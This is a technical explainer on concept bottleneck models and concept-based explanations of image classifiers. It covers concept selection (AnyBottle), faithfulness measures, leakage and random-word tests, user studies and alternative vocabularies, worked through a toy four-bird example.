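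### The scoring rule on the toy birds

We can apply the rule to the toy birds without the shortlist of steps 2 and 3. Suppose the teacher gives each bird a score of 1 for its own class and 0 for the others. With the averages subtracted, the dot products of "red breast" (c1) with the outputs are ½, ½, −½ and −½. This vector has length 1, and dividing by √2, the length of c1, gives 0.707. For "red breast with hooked beak" (c4), the dot products are ¾, −¼, −¼ and −¼. This vector has length 0.866, and dividing by 1, the length of c4, leaves it larger than 0.707, so we select c4 first.

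The table continues this calculation and repeats it for separating birds A and D from B and C. Ties go to the concept listed first.

| Task | Round | c1 "red breast" | c2 "red chest" | c3 "hooked beak" | c4 | c5 "has wings" | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four classes | 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.866 | 0 | c4 |
| | 2 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.577 | – | 0 | c1 |
| | 3 | – | 0 | 0.5 | – | 0 | c3 |
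| {A, D} or {B, C} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.707 | 0 | c4 |
| | 2 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | – | 0 | c1 |
| | 3 | – | 0 | 0.5 | – | 0 | c3 |

The score of "red chest" drops to 0 once "red breast" is in the set, however many other concepts the set contains, whereas the averaged penalty in mRMR weakened with every addition. "Has wings" scores 0 throughout because the fit includes a constant. Without the constant and the subtraction of averages, all five concepts would tie at 1 in the first round of the four-class task.

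With four classes, the method ends up with three concepts, although a linear head needs only c1 and c3 to identify every bird. It picks c4 first because the formula divides by the length of the concept's list of scores, and rare concepts have short lists. Alone, c1 and c4 each explain a third of the variance in the teacher's outputs. With the change from information pursuit, the first four concepts would all tie with a score of 1. AnyBottle never removes a feature that later additions have made unnecessary. A final pass that tried deleting each concept in turn would remove c4 and keep c1 and c3.

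In the second task, the method finds exactly the three concepts a linear head needs, while mRMR picked "has wings" second. The score of "hooked beak" rises from 0 to 0.333 and then to 0.5 as the set grows, because the residual reflects what the other concepts have already explained. If c4 weren't in the pool, every candidate would score 0 in the first round, as with conditional mutual information, and AnyBottle would stop without selecting anything.

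### How well AnyBottle works

Stammer and colleagues compared AnyBottle with a linear classifier trained on the whole SAE dictionary. On five of the six image datasets, AnyBottle used 16 to 60 times fewer features than were active in the full dictionary, with little or no loss of accuracy. This comparison favors AnyBottle, since the full classifier wasn't trained to use few features. A harder test is the ablation in which the researchers chose the features at random. The gap is the student's balanced accuracy minus the teacher's, in percentage points.

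| Dataset | Concepts, AnyBottle | Gap | Concepts, random choice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (10 varied classes) | 34 | +0.3 | 185 | +0.2 |
| 10 dog breeds | 37 | −1.8 | 129 | −1.4 |
| 15 machines | 110 | +0.3 | 265 | +0.4 |
| 20 animals and machines | 76 | −0.3 | 150 | −0.9 |
| 102 flowers | 166 | +1.1 | 231 | +1.0 |
| 7 kinds of skin lesion | 447 | −2.2 | 428 | −11.7 |
| Average | 145 | −0.4 | 231 | −2.1 |

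The skin-lesion dataset accounts for nearly all of the difference in average accuracy. On the other five datasets, both versions average within 0.2 points of the teacher, but AnyBottle needs about 85 features and random choice about 192. Careful selection roughly halves the vocabulary for ordinary photographs, which is useful but far less than a factor of 16. The selected features were also more coherent. The image patches that most activate a feature had an average similarity score of 0.36 with AnyBottle and 0.27 with random choice.

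AnyBottle's concept sets are small partly because of the pool it selects from. Before selection, the researchers fine-tuned the SAE on each dataset to preserve the information the teacher uses. Without this step, AnyBottle needed 81 features for Imagenette instead of 34, and 404 for the flowers instead of 166. For the animal-and-machine dataset, however, it needed 58 features without fine-tuning and 76 with it.

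The skin lesions are the clear exception to the claim that a small vocabulary is enough. The seven classes needed 447 features, about half of those active in the dictionary, and the student needed 135 to reach even 90% of its final accuracy. Stammer and colleagues attribute this to difficult, unbalanced classes and a weak, noisy teacher. The general-purpose SAE was also a poor match for close-up photographs of skin, since the gap to the teacher was 12.4 points without fine-tuning. This exception matters because medical imaging is one of the areas where people most want explanations.

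### What the method can't add

AnyBottle adds features that help the student agree with the teacher, whether or not those features are a sound basis for classification. If the teacher recognises squirrels by the grass around them, the grass is a blind spot until the student uses it too. This helps someone who wants to explain the teacher, provided the feature is named accurately. Someone who wants a better classifier has to find and remove such shortcuts by hand, though they are easier to find in a list of 34 names than in one of 8,192.

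The method also can't add a concept that the pool lacks. Suppose the toy pool contained only "red breast", "red chest" and "has wings". After the method selected "red breast", the other two would score 0 and it would stop, with A still indistinguishable from B. The remaining scores are also 0 when the selected concepts explain everything, so the analyst has to check the size of the residual to tell whether the vocabulary is finished or the pool is exhausted. If the residual is still large, the analyst can search the images with the largest residuals for a shared feature, which for A and B would be the shape of the beak.

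### Accuracy, explained variance and faithfulness as stopping rules

AnyBottle stops when any of four conditions holds:

- No candidate survives the shortlist, or all the scores are below a minimum.
- The student's validation accuracy is within a set tolerance of the teacher's.
- Neither validation accuracy nor explained variance has improved for a set number of rounds, usually 10 or 20.
- The selection reaches the maximum number of rounds.

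It then returns the set from the round with the best validation accuracy. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the residual's variance to the variance of the teacher's outputs.

It is important to keep adding concepts after a round without improvement, because a necessary concept may not raise accuracy at first. In the second toy task, accuracy is 75% with c4 alone, stays at 75% when "red breast" is added, and reaches 100% only when "hooked beak" is added too. A rule that stopped at the first round without a gain in accuracy would miss the last concept. Explained variance does rise in the second round, from 0.33 to 0.5, so it is useful to track both measures.

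The accuracy gap is easy to understand, but a small tolerance can be more precise than the data allow. The dog dataset has 700 validation images, so a single image changes accuracy by 0.14 points, more than the default tolerance of 0.1. The selected set did slightly better than the teacher on those images but 1.8 points worse on the test images. After dozens of rounds on the same validation set, some of the apparent improvement is probably luck. Raising the tolerance to 0.2 points reduced the Imagenette vocabulary from 34 features to 25 and lowered test accuracy by 0.6 points. The flower vocabulary grew from 166 to 188, probably because of variation between runs, since a looser tolerance shouldn't make a run longer.

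A weak teacher can also make the rule stop too early. Stammer and colleagues tested AnyBottle on sentences from medical abstracts, using a language model that did only slightly better than chance as the teacher. With 23 features, the student beat the teacher by 16 points but reached only 44% accuracy, while a linear classifier on the full dictionary reached 71%. It is safer to compare the student with both the teacher and the best classifier available for the same features.

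For explanations of an existing model, matching its accuracy is not enough. In 2026, Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, proposed SURF, which tests whether a reader could calculate the model's outputs from the explanation. For each class i, it computes

ŷᵢ = Σ αᵢₖ · pᵢₖ,

where pᵢₖ is the score of concept k in the explanation for class i, and αᵢₖ is the importance that the explanation gives it. SURF compares these results with the model's real outputs for every class in two ways. One is the average absolute error of the class scores. The other converts the scores to probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences. If the model gives four classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the explanation implies 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the distance is 0.3, although both favour the same class.

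Kumar and Ahuja checked the measure on explanations of known quality. They took a perfect explanation, built from the model's own final weights, and replaced the importances with random numbers. The explanation's top class still matched the model's for 97.5% of the images, but the distance between their probabilities rose from 0 to 0.86. When they also made the concepts random, agreement fell to 1.3%. The version of completeness they tested, which trains an extra network, gave 9% agreement for the perfect explanation and 97.6% for the random one. The 9% is odd, because the perfect concepts already contain the class scores, and it may be due to how the network was trained. Even so, the 97.6% shows that a flexible network can extract the class from meaningless concepts.

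On the four-class toy task, these criteria rank vocabularies differently. The table uses the least-squares fit for the last two columns.

| Vocabulary | Best accuracy | Explained variance | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| c4 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| c4 and c1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.125 |
| c1 and c3 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| c4, c1 and c3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Concepts c1 and c3 are enough to classify every bird, but reproducing the teacher's scores exactly also requires c4. Judged by average error, c1 and c3 are no better than c4 alone and worse than c1 and c4 together, even though c1 and c4 don't separate C from D. A CBM that only has to classify can therefore stop at c1 and c3, but an explanation of how strongly an existing model favours each class needs c4 as well.

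Kumar and Ahuja also used SURF to choose the number of concepts, which earlier discovery methods had set arbitrarily, at values such as 10 or 25. They ran seven methods with increasing numbers of concepts on a dataset of 101 object classes. Only MCD and HU-MCD, the methods that give each concept several dimensions, improved steadily and then levelled off. Kumar and Ahuja suggest stopping at that plateau. SAEs improved at first and then fluctuated, and the other four improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of the two measures, so the plateau rule doesn't help with most of these methods. SURF also applies only to a model's final layer, where the outputs are a linear function of the internal numbers.

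### Using fewer concepts for each image

A model with a large concept vocabulary can still give short explanations if it uses only a small part of that vocabulary for each image. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) introduced UCBM, which discovers concepts in a trained classifier by decomposing its activations into shared directions. For each image, UCBM scores every concept, subtracts a learned offset from each score, keeps the k highest results and sets the rest to 0 before the linear head. The table gives the results on ImageNet. VLG-CBM was the most accurate earlier CBM in the comparison.

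| Model | Concepts that affect the scores of one image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 4,238 | 78.1% |
| VLG-CBM | 3,019 | 78.8% |
| UCBM, all concepts | 3,000 | 79.8% |
| UCBM, 42 highest | 42 | 79.3% |
| Original classifier | – | 80.9% |

Keeping 42 of the 3,000 concepts lowered accuracy by only half a point. On the bird dataset, however, UCBM kept about a third of its concepts for each image. Schrodi and colleagues also found that accuracy rose with the total number of concepts, so a large vocabulary still helps even when the explanation for each image is short.

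The counts for the older models are easy to misread because they include every concept that affects any class's score. Label-free CBMs aim for only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class, so explaining why the "tiger" score is high takes about 30 concepts, but fully explaining why it beat the other 999 scores could involve thousands.

Schrodi and colleagues repeated the experiment with random directions in place of the discovered concepts. When many concepts are active (large k), a classifier can still be accurate with random directions, which is a sign of leakage. As k decreased, accuracy fell quickly with random directions but stayed high with the discovered concepts. A small k therefore helps limit leakage as well as making the explanations easier to read.

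UCBM's k is the same for every image, but AnyBottle can adjust the number of features it uses for each one. It trains its final head with nested dropout, which keeps only the first few features in the order of selection and sets the rest to 0. The cut-off is chosen at random at each training step, so the head learns to classify from any initial part of the list. For a new image, the model adds features in order and stops once its confidence passes a threshold. It needed two active features to pass 90% on an image of a gorilla and 14 to reach 95% on one of a polar bear.

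This rule depends on the model's confidence, which can be high when the answer is wrong. It can also produce strange explanations for classes that lack the selected features. Bird D, for example, has none of c4, c1 and c3. A head can recognise it by their absence, but an explanation that lists only active concepts would be empty.

### How many concepts people can handle

None of these rules takes the reader into account. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested readers in an experiment with 125 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Three of the four groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Participants in these groups marked which concepts were present in a photograph, watched the scores of four possible scene classes change with their answers, and then guessed which class the model had predicted. The fourth group saw ten example images for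 each class instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Share of present concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct guesses of the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

People with longer lists spent more time on each image but less on each concept, about 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts and 2.2 seconds with 8. They also overlooked more of the concepts that were present. Their guesses about the model were about as accurate as those of people with shorter lists, and barely better than those of people who had only seen examples. Scores for both recognition and guessing varied widely between participants, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 points.

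The researchers then showed participants how often explanations of different sizes matched the model's output, and asked which size they preferred. The most popular choice was 16 concepts (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%). Only 6% chose 64, which leaves about 12% for 4, the smallest option.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend fewer than 32 concepts, but their results don't show a sharp limit there. The recognition task didn't include longer lists, and the largest drop came between 8 and 16 concepts. Nearly three-quarters of the participants preferred 16 or fewer. For explanations that people check item by item, 8 to 16 concepts therefore looks like a better target than 32. Other readers may have different preferences, since the participants had little experience with machine learning. The researchers note that a developer looking for errors might accept a longer list if it matched the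 model more closely.

Two newer user studies don't establish how many concepts to use. Participants in Schrodi and colleagues' study strongly preferred UCBM's explanations to those of a label-free CBM, but the two models differed in which concepts they used as well as how many. The HU-MCD study of 2025 tested whether people could recognise individual concepts. Kumar and Ahuja cite research on working memory in favour of short explanations, but someone reading a written list doesn't have to remember it.

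The recommendation to use fewer than 32 concepts explicitly applies to each explanation. The experiment couldn't separate the number per explanation from the size of the vocabulary, because participants checked the whole list for every image. For someone who reads only individual explanations, only the number per explanation matters, and a vocabulary of 3,000 concepts is acceptable if each explanation uses ten. Applying the limit to the whole vocabulary would reduce the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' model slightly on CUB but by more than half on LAD.

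If someone has to approve the vocabulary, their time also limits its size. At one minute per concept, checking 3,000 concepts takes 50 hours, while checking AnyBottle's 34 for Imagenette takes about half an hour. Users may also need the full list to correct mistakes. If the detector misses bird A's hooked beak, an explanation that lists only active concepts will include "red breast" but not "hooked beak". To correct the mistake, the user has to know that "hooked beak" is in the vocabulary and look it up.

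## Checking the chosen vocabulary

A reader can spot a wrong name or a repeated phrase in a finished vocabulary, but checking whether the classifier uses the concepts as their names suggest requires tests on the trained model. Each of the five tests below can miss faults that another would catch.

### Replacing the concepts with random words

The analyst replaces the chosen vocabulary with the same number of random words, retrains the head and compares accuracy. If the random words do nearly as well, the accuracy of the chosen vocabulary is no evidence that its words describe the classes.

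In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran this test on CUB with CLIP, using random phrases of one to five words drawn from the whole English vocabulary. With 512 phrases, these did as well as attributes GPT-3 had suggested for the birds. Cutting the number to 256 lowered accuracy only slightly, but with 64 the accuracy of the random phrases fell sharply.

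The number 512 matters because this version of CLIP describes each image with 512 numbers. If it used only two numbers, x and y, and the text vectors for "parliament" and "teaspoon" were (1, 0) and (1, 1), the concept scores, computed as dot products, would be x and x + y. A head can recover y by subtracting the first score from the second, so no information is lost, even though neither word has anything to do with the image.

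Yan and colleagues suggest that random words work because their CLIP vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. The example shows that right angles aren't necessary. Any 512 vectors work if none is a weighted sum of the others, although the head's weights are harder to estimate when the vectors are nearly parallel. That difficulty may be why phrases that all combined random colours with "wings" did worse than random words in large vocabularies. They did better in small ones, presumably because they described birds.

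Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove a general version. Suppose the image embedding has d numbers and the concept layer consists of k random directions. A linear head on those k scores can imitate any linear classifier on the full embedding with an expected squared error of at most

λ · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖² when k is less than d, and 0 otherwise,

where w is the weight vector of the classifier and λ is the variance of the embedding in the direction where it varies most. For d = 512, the factor in brackets is 0.875 with 64 concepts, 0.5 with 256 and 0 with 512. The actual loss can be much smaller than this upper limit, and a classifier only needs the right class to have the highest score. That fits with how little accuracy Yan and colleagues lost at 256.

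Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare models at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for each class. A low NEC limits what random words can contribute. Five random vectors in 512 dimensions capture on average 5/512, or about 1%, of the squared length of the weight vector a class needs. Choosing the best five from 10,000 random phrases raises this only to about 13%. At an NEC of 5, VLG-CBM beat earlier methods by 4.3 to 51.1 percentage points in accuracy on five datasets. Averaged over several NEC values, the lead ranged from 0.5 to 29.8 points. Part of this lead comes from VLG-CBM's better concept labels, which an object detector supplies, so the lead doesn't reflect the choice of words alone.

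The problem persists in newer models. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* used terms from an article on Roman law and strings of random letters, such as "mdacdbud", as concepts. On 100 ImageNet classes, linear CBMs reached more than 85% accuracy with either set. The paper used 2,500 random strings with an image network that outputs 2,048 numbers, so by the theorem even a random concept layer of that size would lose no information. When the concept layer and the head are both linear, together they form a single linear classifier on the image features.

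As a remedy, the paper adds a non-linear step to the network that predicts the concept scores. With this step, the model reached 85.5% accuracy using relevant concepts and about 25 points less using random strings. That is still about 60%, where guessing would give 1%, so the step exposes the problem without removing it. The step also lowers accuracy, since an ordinary linear classifier on the same image features reached 91.3%.

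A related check, which needs no retraining, measures how concentrated the concept scores are. For each image, the paper converts the 100 highest scores to proportions and computes their entropy, which is lower when a few concepts dominate. On the ImageNet classes, the entropy was 3.66 for the relevant vocabulary and 4.50 for the Roman law terms, equivalent to an even spread over about 39 and 90 concepts. On CUB, it was 4.31 for the expert attributes and 4.49 for the legal terms, or about 74 and 89 concepts. The difference on CUB may be small because many bird attributes loosely fit any one bird. Duplicate concepts also raise the entropy, so a high value can indicate repetition as well as irrelevance.

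A vocabulary that beats random words may still be the wrong one for the classes. Yan and colleagues trained a set of vectors to classify the birds and then replaced each vector with its nearest phrase in a pool. With 32 phrases, they reached 60.3% accuracy using a pool written for the CUB species and 60.4% using one written for ImageNet's classes. The ImageNet pool had some relevance, since ImageNet includes dozens of kinds of bird, but accuracy didn't reveal which pool was written for these species. The random-word test also evaluates the vocabulary as a whole, so a few meaningless concepts can go unnoticed among good ones.

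### Testing the scores for leakage

Leakage can give a model high accuracy even when every concept is relevant and every detector is correct. Suppose the only concept for the four toy birds is "red breast", and the detector gives these scores:

| Bird | Red breast | Hooked beak | Score for "red breast" | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 0.83 | 1 |
| B | yes | no | 0.91 | 1 |
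| C | no | yes | 0.12 | 0 |
| D | no | no | 0.05 | 0 |

The detector's scores are right every time when rounded to yes or no. But a linear head can also use the differences between 0.83 and 0.91 and between 0.12 and 0.05. For each bird, the head can compute 2ms − m², where m is the bird's usual score and s is the score of a new image. The result is highest for the bird whose usual score is closest to s, so the head identifies all four. The completeness of the vocabulary therefore appears to be 1, although yes-or-no answers about the red breast would support only 0.33. The scores also contain information about the beak, which a reader who sees "red breast: 0.83" cannot know.

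An incomplete vocabulary encourages leakage because training rewards accuracy. If the head can't use the named concept to separate A from B, the detector can reduce the error by shifting its score slightly when the beak is hooked. If the vocabulary included "hooked beak", this shift wouldn't help. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez linked leakage to insufficient concept sets in 2022. Sinha and Zhang report that the three proposed a side channel through which the model also uses the image directly, so that the concept scores needn't contain the missing information. The information in the side channel is unnamed, so part of the prediction remains unexplained.

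One simple test for leakage is to round the scores, retrain the head and see how much accuracy drops. In the example, it drops from 100% to 50%. Another is to compare how much information the scores and the true answers contain. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini et al., 2025) distinguishes leakage between concepts and the task from leakage between concepts. In the example, the true answers for "red breast" carry 1 bit about the bird and the scores carry 2, so 1 bit has leaked about the task. The true answers carry no information about the beak but the scores determine it, so 1 bit has also leaked between concepts. These values are harder to estimate with real scores, because four images will nearly always have four different scores, even if the differences are noise. The measurement therefore needs many images per class.

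In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) tested how well three kinds of classifier could classify each photograph from the annotators' concept labels alone. The best reached 37.5% accuracy, compared with more than 70% reported for widely used CBMs. They treat 37.5% as a rough reference point, because only one annotator labelled each photograph and a yes-or-no answer can't record how red a breast is. The figure also depends on the set-up, as Yan and colleagues reached 47.4% with human labels for all 312 attributes. CLIP's scores for the same number of human-designed attributes gave 52.6%, and the higher accuracy could reflect cleaner measurement, leakage or both.

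To find the source of the extra accuracy, Saralajew and colleagues then restricted an image network so that each of its features depended only on a small patch of the picture. The accuracy of predicting the class from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Much of the class information had evidently come from parts of the picture that a local concept shouldn't need.

Rounding doesn't help with this kind of leakage. CUB's majority-vote labels are the same for every photograph of a species, so a network can recognise the species first and then return its row of 112 answers. The scores would be exactly 0 or 1 and match the standard labels, even for a photograph in which the legs are out of view. These labels agree with the annotators' answers for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can score well above 82% only by inferring concepts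 from the species. This is a little too strong, because some of the disagreement comes from annotators' mistakes, but the accuracy of about 91% that several CBMs achieve is still weaker evidence of concept recognition than it looks.

One can detect this by covering the relevant part of the bird and checking whether the score falls. Saralajew and colleagues found that the scores of a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a vector instead of a single number, barely changed. They also cite tests by Jeon and colleagues in which the scores of label-free CBMs kept 87% to 90% of their value after the concept's region was removed. In a hummingbird example from Huang and colleagues, several concept scores rose when the relevant regions were covered, and the model still classified the species correctly. Covering part of an image creates an unnatural picture, so a single odd result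 means little, but if a score never changes when the relevant part is covered, the concept needs a different name or a better detector.

Extra information in a score isn't always a fault. Bird B's breast may really be redder, and 0.91 would then describe it accurately. Saralajew and colleagues also cite Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that a model with an incomplete vocabulary may need some leakage to remain accurate. Leakage is useful evidence when choosing concepts, because if rounding makes the model confuse A with B, the vocabulary probably lacks a concept that separates them.

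### Correcting concepts and watching the prediction

A CBM's accuracy should improve when a person corrects its concept scores. The usual test replaces the predicted scores with the true labels, a few at a time, and records the accuracy after each step. A correction that makes a right prediction wrong is a cause for concern.

Correcting the leaking toy model's scores can make its answers wrong. Bird A has a red breast, so a user might reasonably raise its score from 0.83 to 1. The score is then closest to B's usual 0.91, so the head changes its answer from A to B. Correcting C's score to 0 likewise changes the answer from C to D. If the user corrects all four birds, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, although every correction is true. The head has learned to use the detector's scores, and what those scores mean may differ from what a person means by the concept's name. Saralajew and colleagues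 give this reason for expecting corrections to cause errors in real models, though they did not test corrections.

Yan and colleagues fixed several wrong bird predictions by changing a single CLIP score by 0.03. The change is easy to make, but a person looking at a beak can't tell whether its score should be 0.03 higher. Examples of successful corrections also don't show how often such a change would make a correct prediction wrong.

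Accuracy after correction can be misleading on CUB. Most simulated corrections use the majority-vote labels, so supplying the whole row of answers identifies the species. This probably explains much of the 98.5% that Chen and colleagues reached with 32 correct answers. At 82% agreement, a person looking at one photograph would differ from the row on about 20 of the 112 answers. A more realistic test would use the annotators' answers for that photograph and leave a score unchanged when the relevant part isn't visible.

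Correcting concepts one at a time also helps. A user who corrects "red breast" but not "red chest" makes only half the intended change, and a test that corrects both together hides this problem. After each correction, the analyst can count how many of the remaining scores contradict it. With only "red breast" and "hooked beak" in the vocabulary, no contradictions are possible. Adding "red breast with hooked beak" gives eight combinations of yes-or-no answers, four of them contradictory.

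Another version of this check removes concepts that should not matter. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) compares its own model with a linear CBM on CIFAR-10, at an NEC of 10. The researchers marked the concepts in the explanations that were clearly irrelevant to their class and set their contributions to zero. The linear model's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 85.1%, and the new model's from 96.2% to 95.1%. The comparison is uneven, because they removed 13 concepts from the linear model and only 5 from the new one. But the linear model clearly depended on irrelevant concepts, which could not be seen from its original accuracy.

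Removing concepts without refitting the head can exaggerate their importance, because the other weights were fitted with those concepts in place. If accuracy recovers after refitting, the vocabulary can do without the removed concepts. When testers correct concept scores, the results also depend on which ones they correct and in what order, so a fair comparison needs the same corrections in the same order for every model. A model can respond properly to every correction and still lack an important concept. The sign of this is that it still misclassifies images after all its concept scores are right.

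### Changing the images that define the concepts

An explanation of an existing classifier also depends on the probe dataset used to produce it. To test how much, the analyst repeats the explanation with another set of labelled images and checks whether the same concepts appear.

Ramaswamy and colleagues did this for a scene classifier, using two parts of Broden, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). They first explained scene classes such as "hockey arena" with each dataset, as described earlier. They then used NetDissect, which labels each neuron with the concept whose image regions best match the neuron's activity. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels from the two datasets. One was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Other labels changed less, such as one that went from "computer" to "tv".

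A neuron might respond to both pool tables and horses, with each dataset revealing only one of the two. The researchers considered this explanation, but the label from one dataset usually scored below the method's threshold of 0.04 in the other. Missing labels may account for more of the changes, because if a dataset has no label for pool tables, the method has to pick something else.

A further test compared two CAVs for each of 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the combined images, one trained on ADE20k and the other on Pascal. Both sets worked well. Given one image with the concept and one without, the ADE20k vectors ranked the image with the concept higher 92% of the time on average, and the Pascal vectors did so 88% of the time. But the average cosine between the two vectors for the same concept was only about 0.08. It was 0.27 for "ceiling", 0.01 for "bag" and −0.02 for "rock".

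Two classifiers can both detect a concept well even though their vectors point in quite different directions. Suppose a bag in the picture raises two of the network's activations equally. If the second activation is very noisy in one dataset, a classifier trained there will rely on the first, and its vector will be close to (1, 0). If the first is noisy in the other dataset, the vector there will be close to (0, 1). Both classifiers detect bags, but the cosine similarity between their vectors is about 0. A class score that depends only on the first activation will seem sensitive to bags when tested with the first vector but not with the second.

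A low cosine between CAVs trained on different datasets means that a conclusion about the classifier may hold for only one set of images, even if neither vector is wrong. To check whether the change of dataset is the cause, the analyst should first train two CAVs on separate halves of each dataset. If the cosine between halves is also low, the cause is probably too few images or an unstable fit. If it is high within each dataset but low between them, the cause is the difference in images.

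Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training data. This is sensible, but such a dataset can preserve a misleading association from the training data. If every picture of a hedge in both datasets includes a path, the two explanations will agree and both will be wrong about hedges. Agreement is more convincing when the datasets differ in how the concepts occur together.

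CBMs built on CLIP have a similar weakness, because the pretrained model determines which images score highly for each phrase. Here the analyst can keep the phrases and change the pretrained model. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* finds that the statistics of concept scores vary between pretrained models, and recommends judging a vocabulary separately for each model.

### Looking for another vocabulary that does as well

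More than one vocabulary may pass all these tests. In *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced BotCL, a model that learns its own concepts while it learns to classify. They remark that the choice of concepts may be arbitrary, since different sets can represent the images equally well, and that the field therefore has no established way to score concepts. To evaluate BotCL's concepts, they used synthetic images of shapes, where the right concepts are known in advance.

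Suppose the toy example had a sixth concept, "long tail", which is true of B and C. Three pairs of concepts would then identify every bird: breast and beak, breast and tail, or beak and tail. Each pair has a completeness of 1 and no mutual information between its members, so the pairs tie on every score in the earlier sections. But the explanation for A depends on which pair is chosen. It is A because it has a red breast and a hooked beak, a red breast and a short tail, or a hooked beak and a short tail. "Long tail" alone would also separate A and D from B and C, whereas a linear head needed three of the original concepts to do so.

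Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, search for such alternatives deliberately. They draw many CBMs at random, favoring more probable ones, and discard those below an accuracy threshold. They then select models from the rest one at a time, each time choosing the one whose concepts differ most from those of the closest model already selected. An expert can then pick the set of concepts that makes the most sense, or accept a single concept and ask for others that complete it.

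The first test used points in six clusters, arranged in a hexagon. Predicting the label requires at least three of the 15 possible concepts, and seven combinations work. Among 20 proposals, the method found six of the seven when it measured the difference between two sets by the share of answers on which they disagreed, but only one when it used cosine similarity. A poor search could therefore lead an analyst to conclude wrongly that a vocabulary is unique. The second test used hospital records, and the method recovered four of five known concepts. Neither test involved photographs, which have far more possible concepts.

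Explanations also differ when the analyst changes what they should achieve. *UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) explained the same scene classifiers in six ways. The explanation had to match either all the class scores or only the predicted class, and its concepts could be yes-or-no labels, probabilities or unrestricted numbers. For each class, the researchers compared the ten most important concepts between every two versions. The median number shared was two for a classifier that only distinguished indoor from outdoor scenes, and one for the classifiers with more classes.

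The overlap is slightly above chance, since two random lists of ten from the original 309 candidates would share about 0.3 concepts on average. It may be too low because the researchers removed correlated concepts separately for each of the three kinds of concept score, so a concept could be available in one version and missing from another. But this can't explain every difference, because the lists also differed when both explanations used yes-or-no labels. For "bedroom", the top concepts were bed, building and pillow ("building" counted against the class) when the explanation had to match all the scores, and cap, buffet and saucepan when it had to match only the predicted class.

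These explanations also differed in how closely they matched the classifier's output. In the version with unrestricted numbers and many scene classes, the average distance from that output was 2.2 when the explanation had to match all the scores and 23.8 when it had to match only the predicted class. Two vocabularies are real alternatives only if they do about equally well on the same criterion, so any comparison should state the criterion.

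Whether having several good vocabularies is a defect depends on what they are for. Someone building a CBM can choose among them, and the finished model will use the chosen concepts, provided they don't leak. In the toy case, a birdwatcher might prefer the breast and the beak because the tail is often hidden. The alternatives are then worth reporting, because the explanation describes only one of several ways to recognise the birds.

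A vocabulary can reproduce an existing classifier's outputs using concepts that merely accompany the ones the classifier uses. The analyst can try to check for this with images in which the concepts do not appear in their usual combinations. Suppose an edited photograph shows a bird with a red breast, a hooked beak and a long tail. A rule based on breast and beak predicts class A, one based on breast and tail predicts B, and one based on beak and tail predicts C. The classifier's output is evidence against at least two of these rules. The classifier may also use all three features, in which case each rule is only partly right. If no such test is possible, the analyst can only report the set of explanations that fit equally well.

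A practical way to check whether the selection is reliable is to repeat it on different samples of the training images and report the share of runs in which each concept appears, along with the range of accuracy. Near-duplicate concepts need to be grouped before counting. Otherwise, if "red breast" appears in half the runs and "red chest" in the other half, both look unreliable even though every run selected the same feature.
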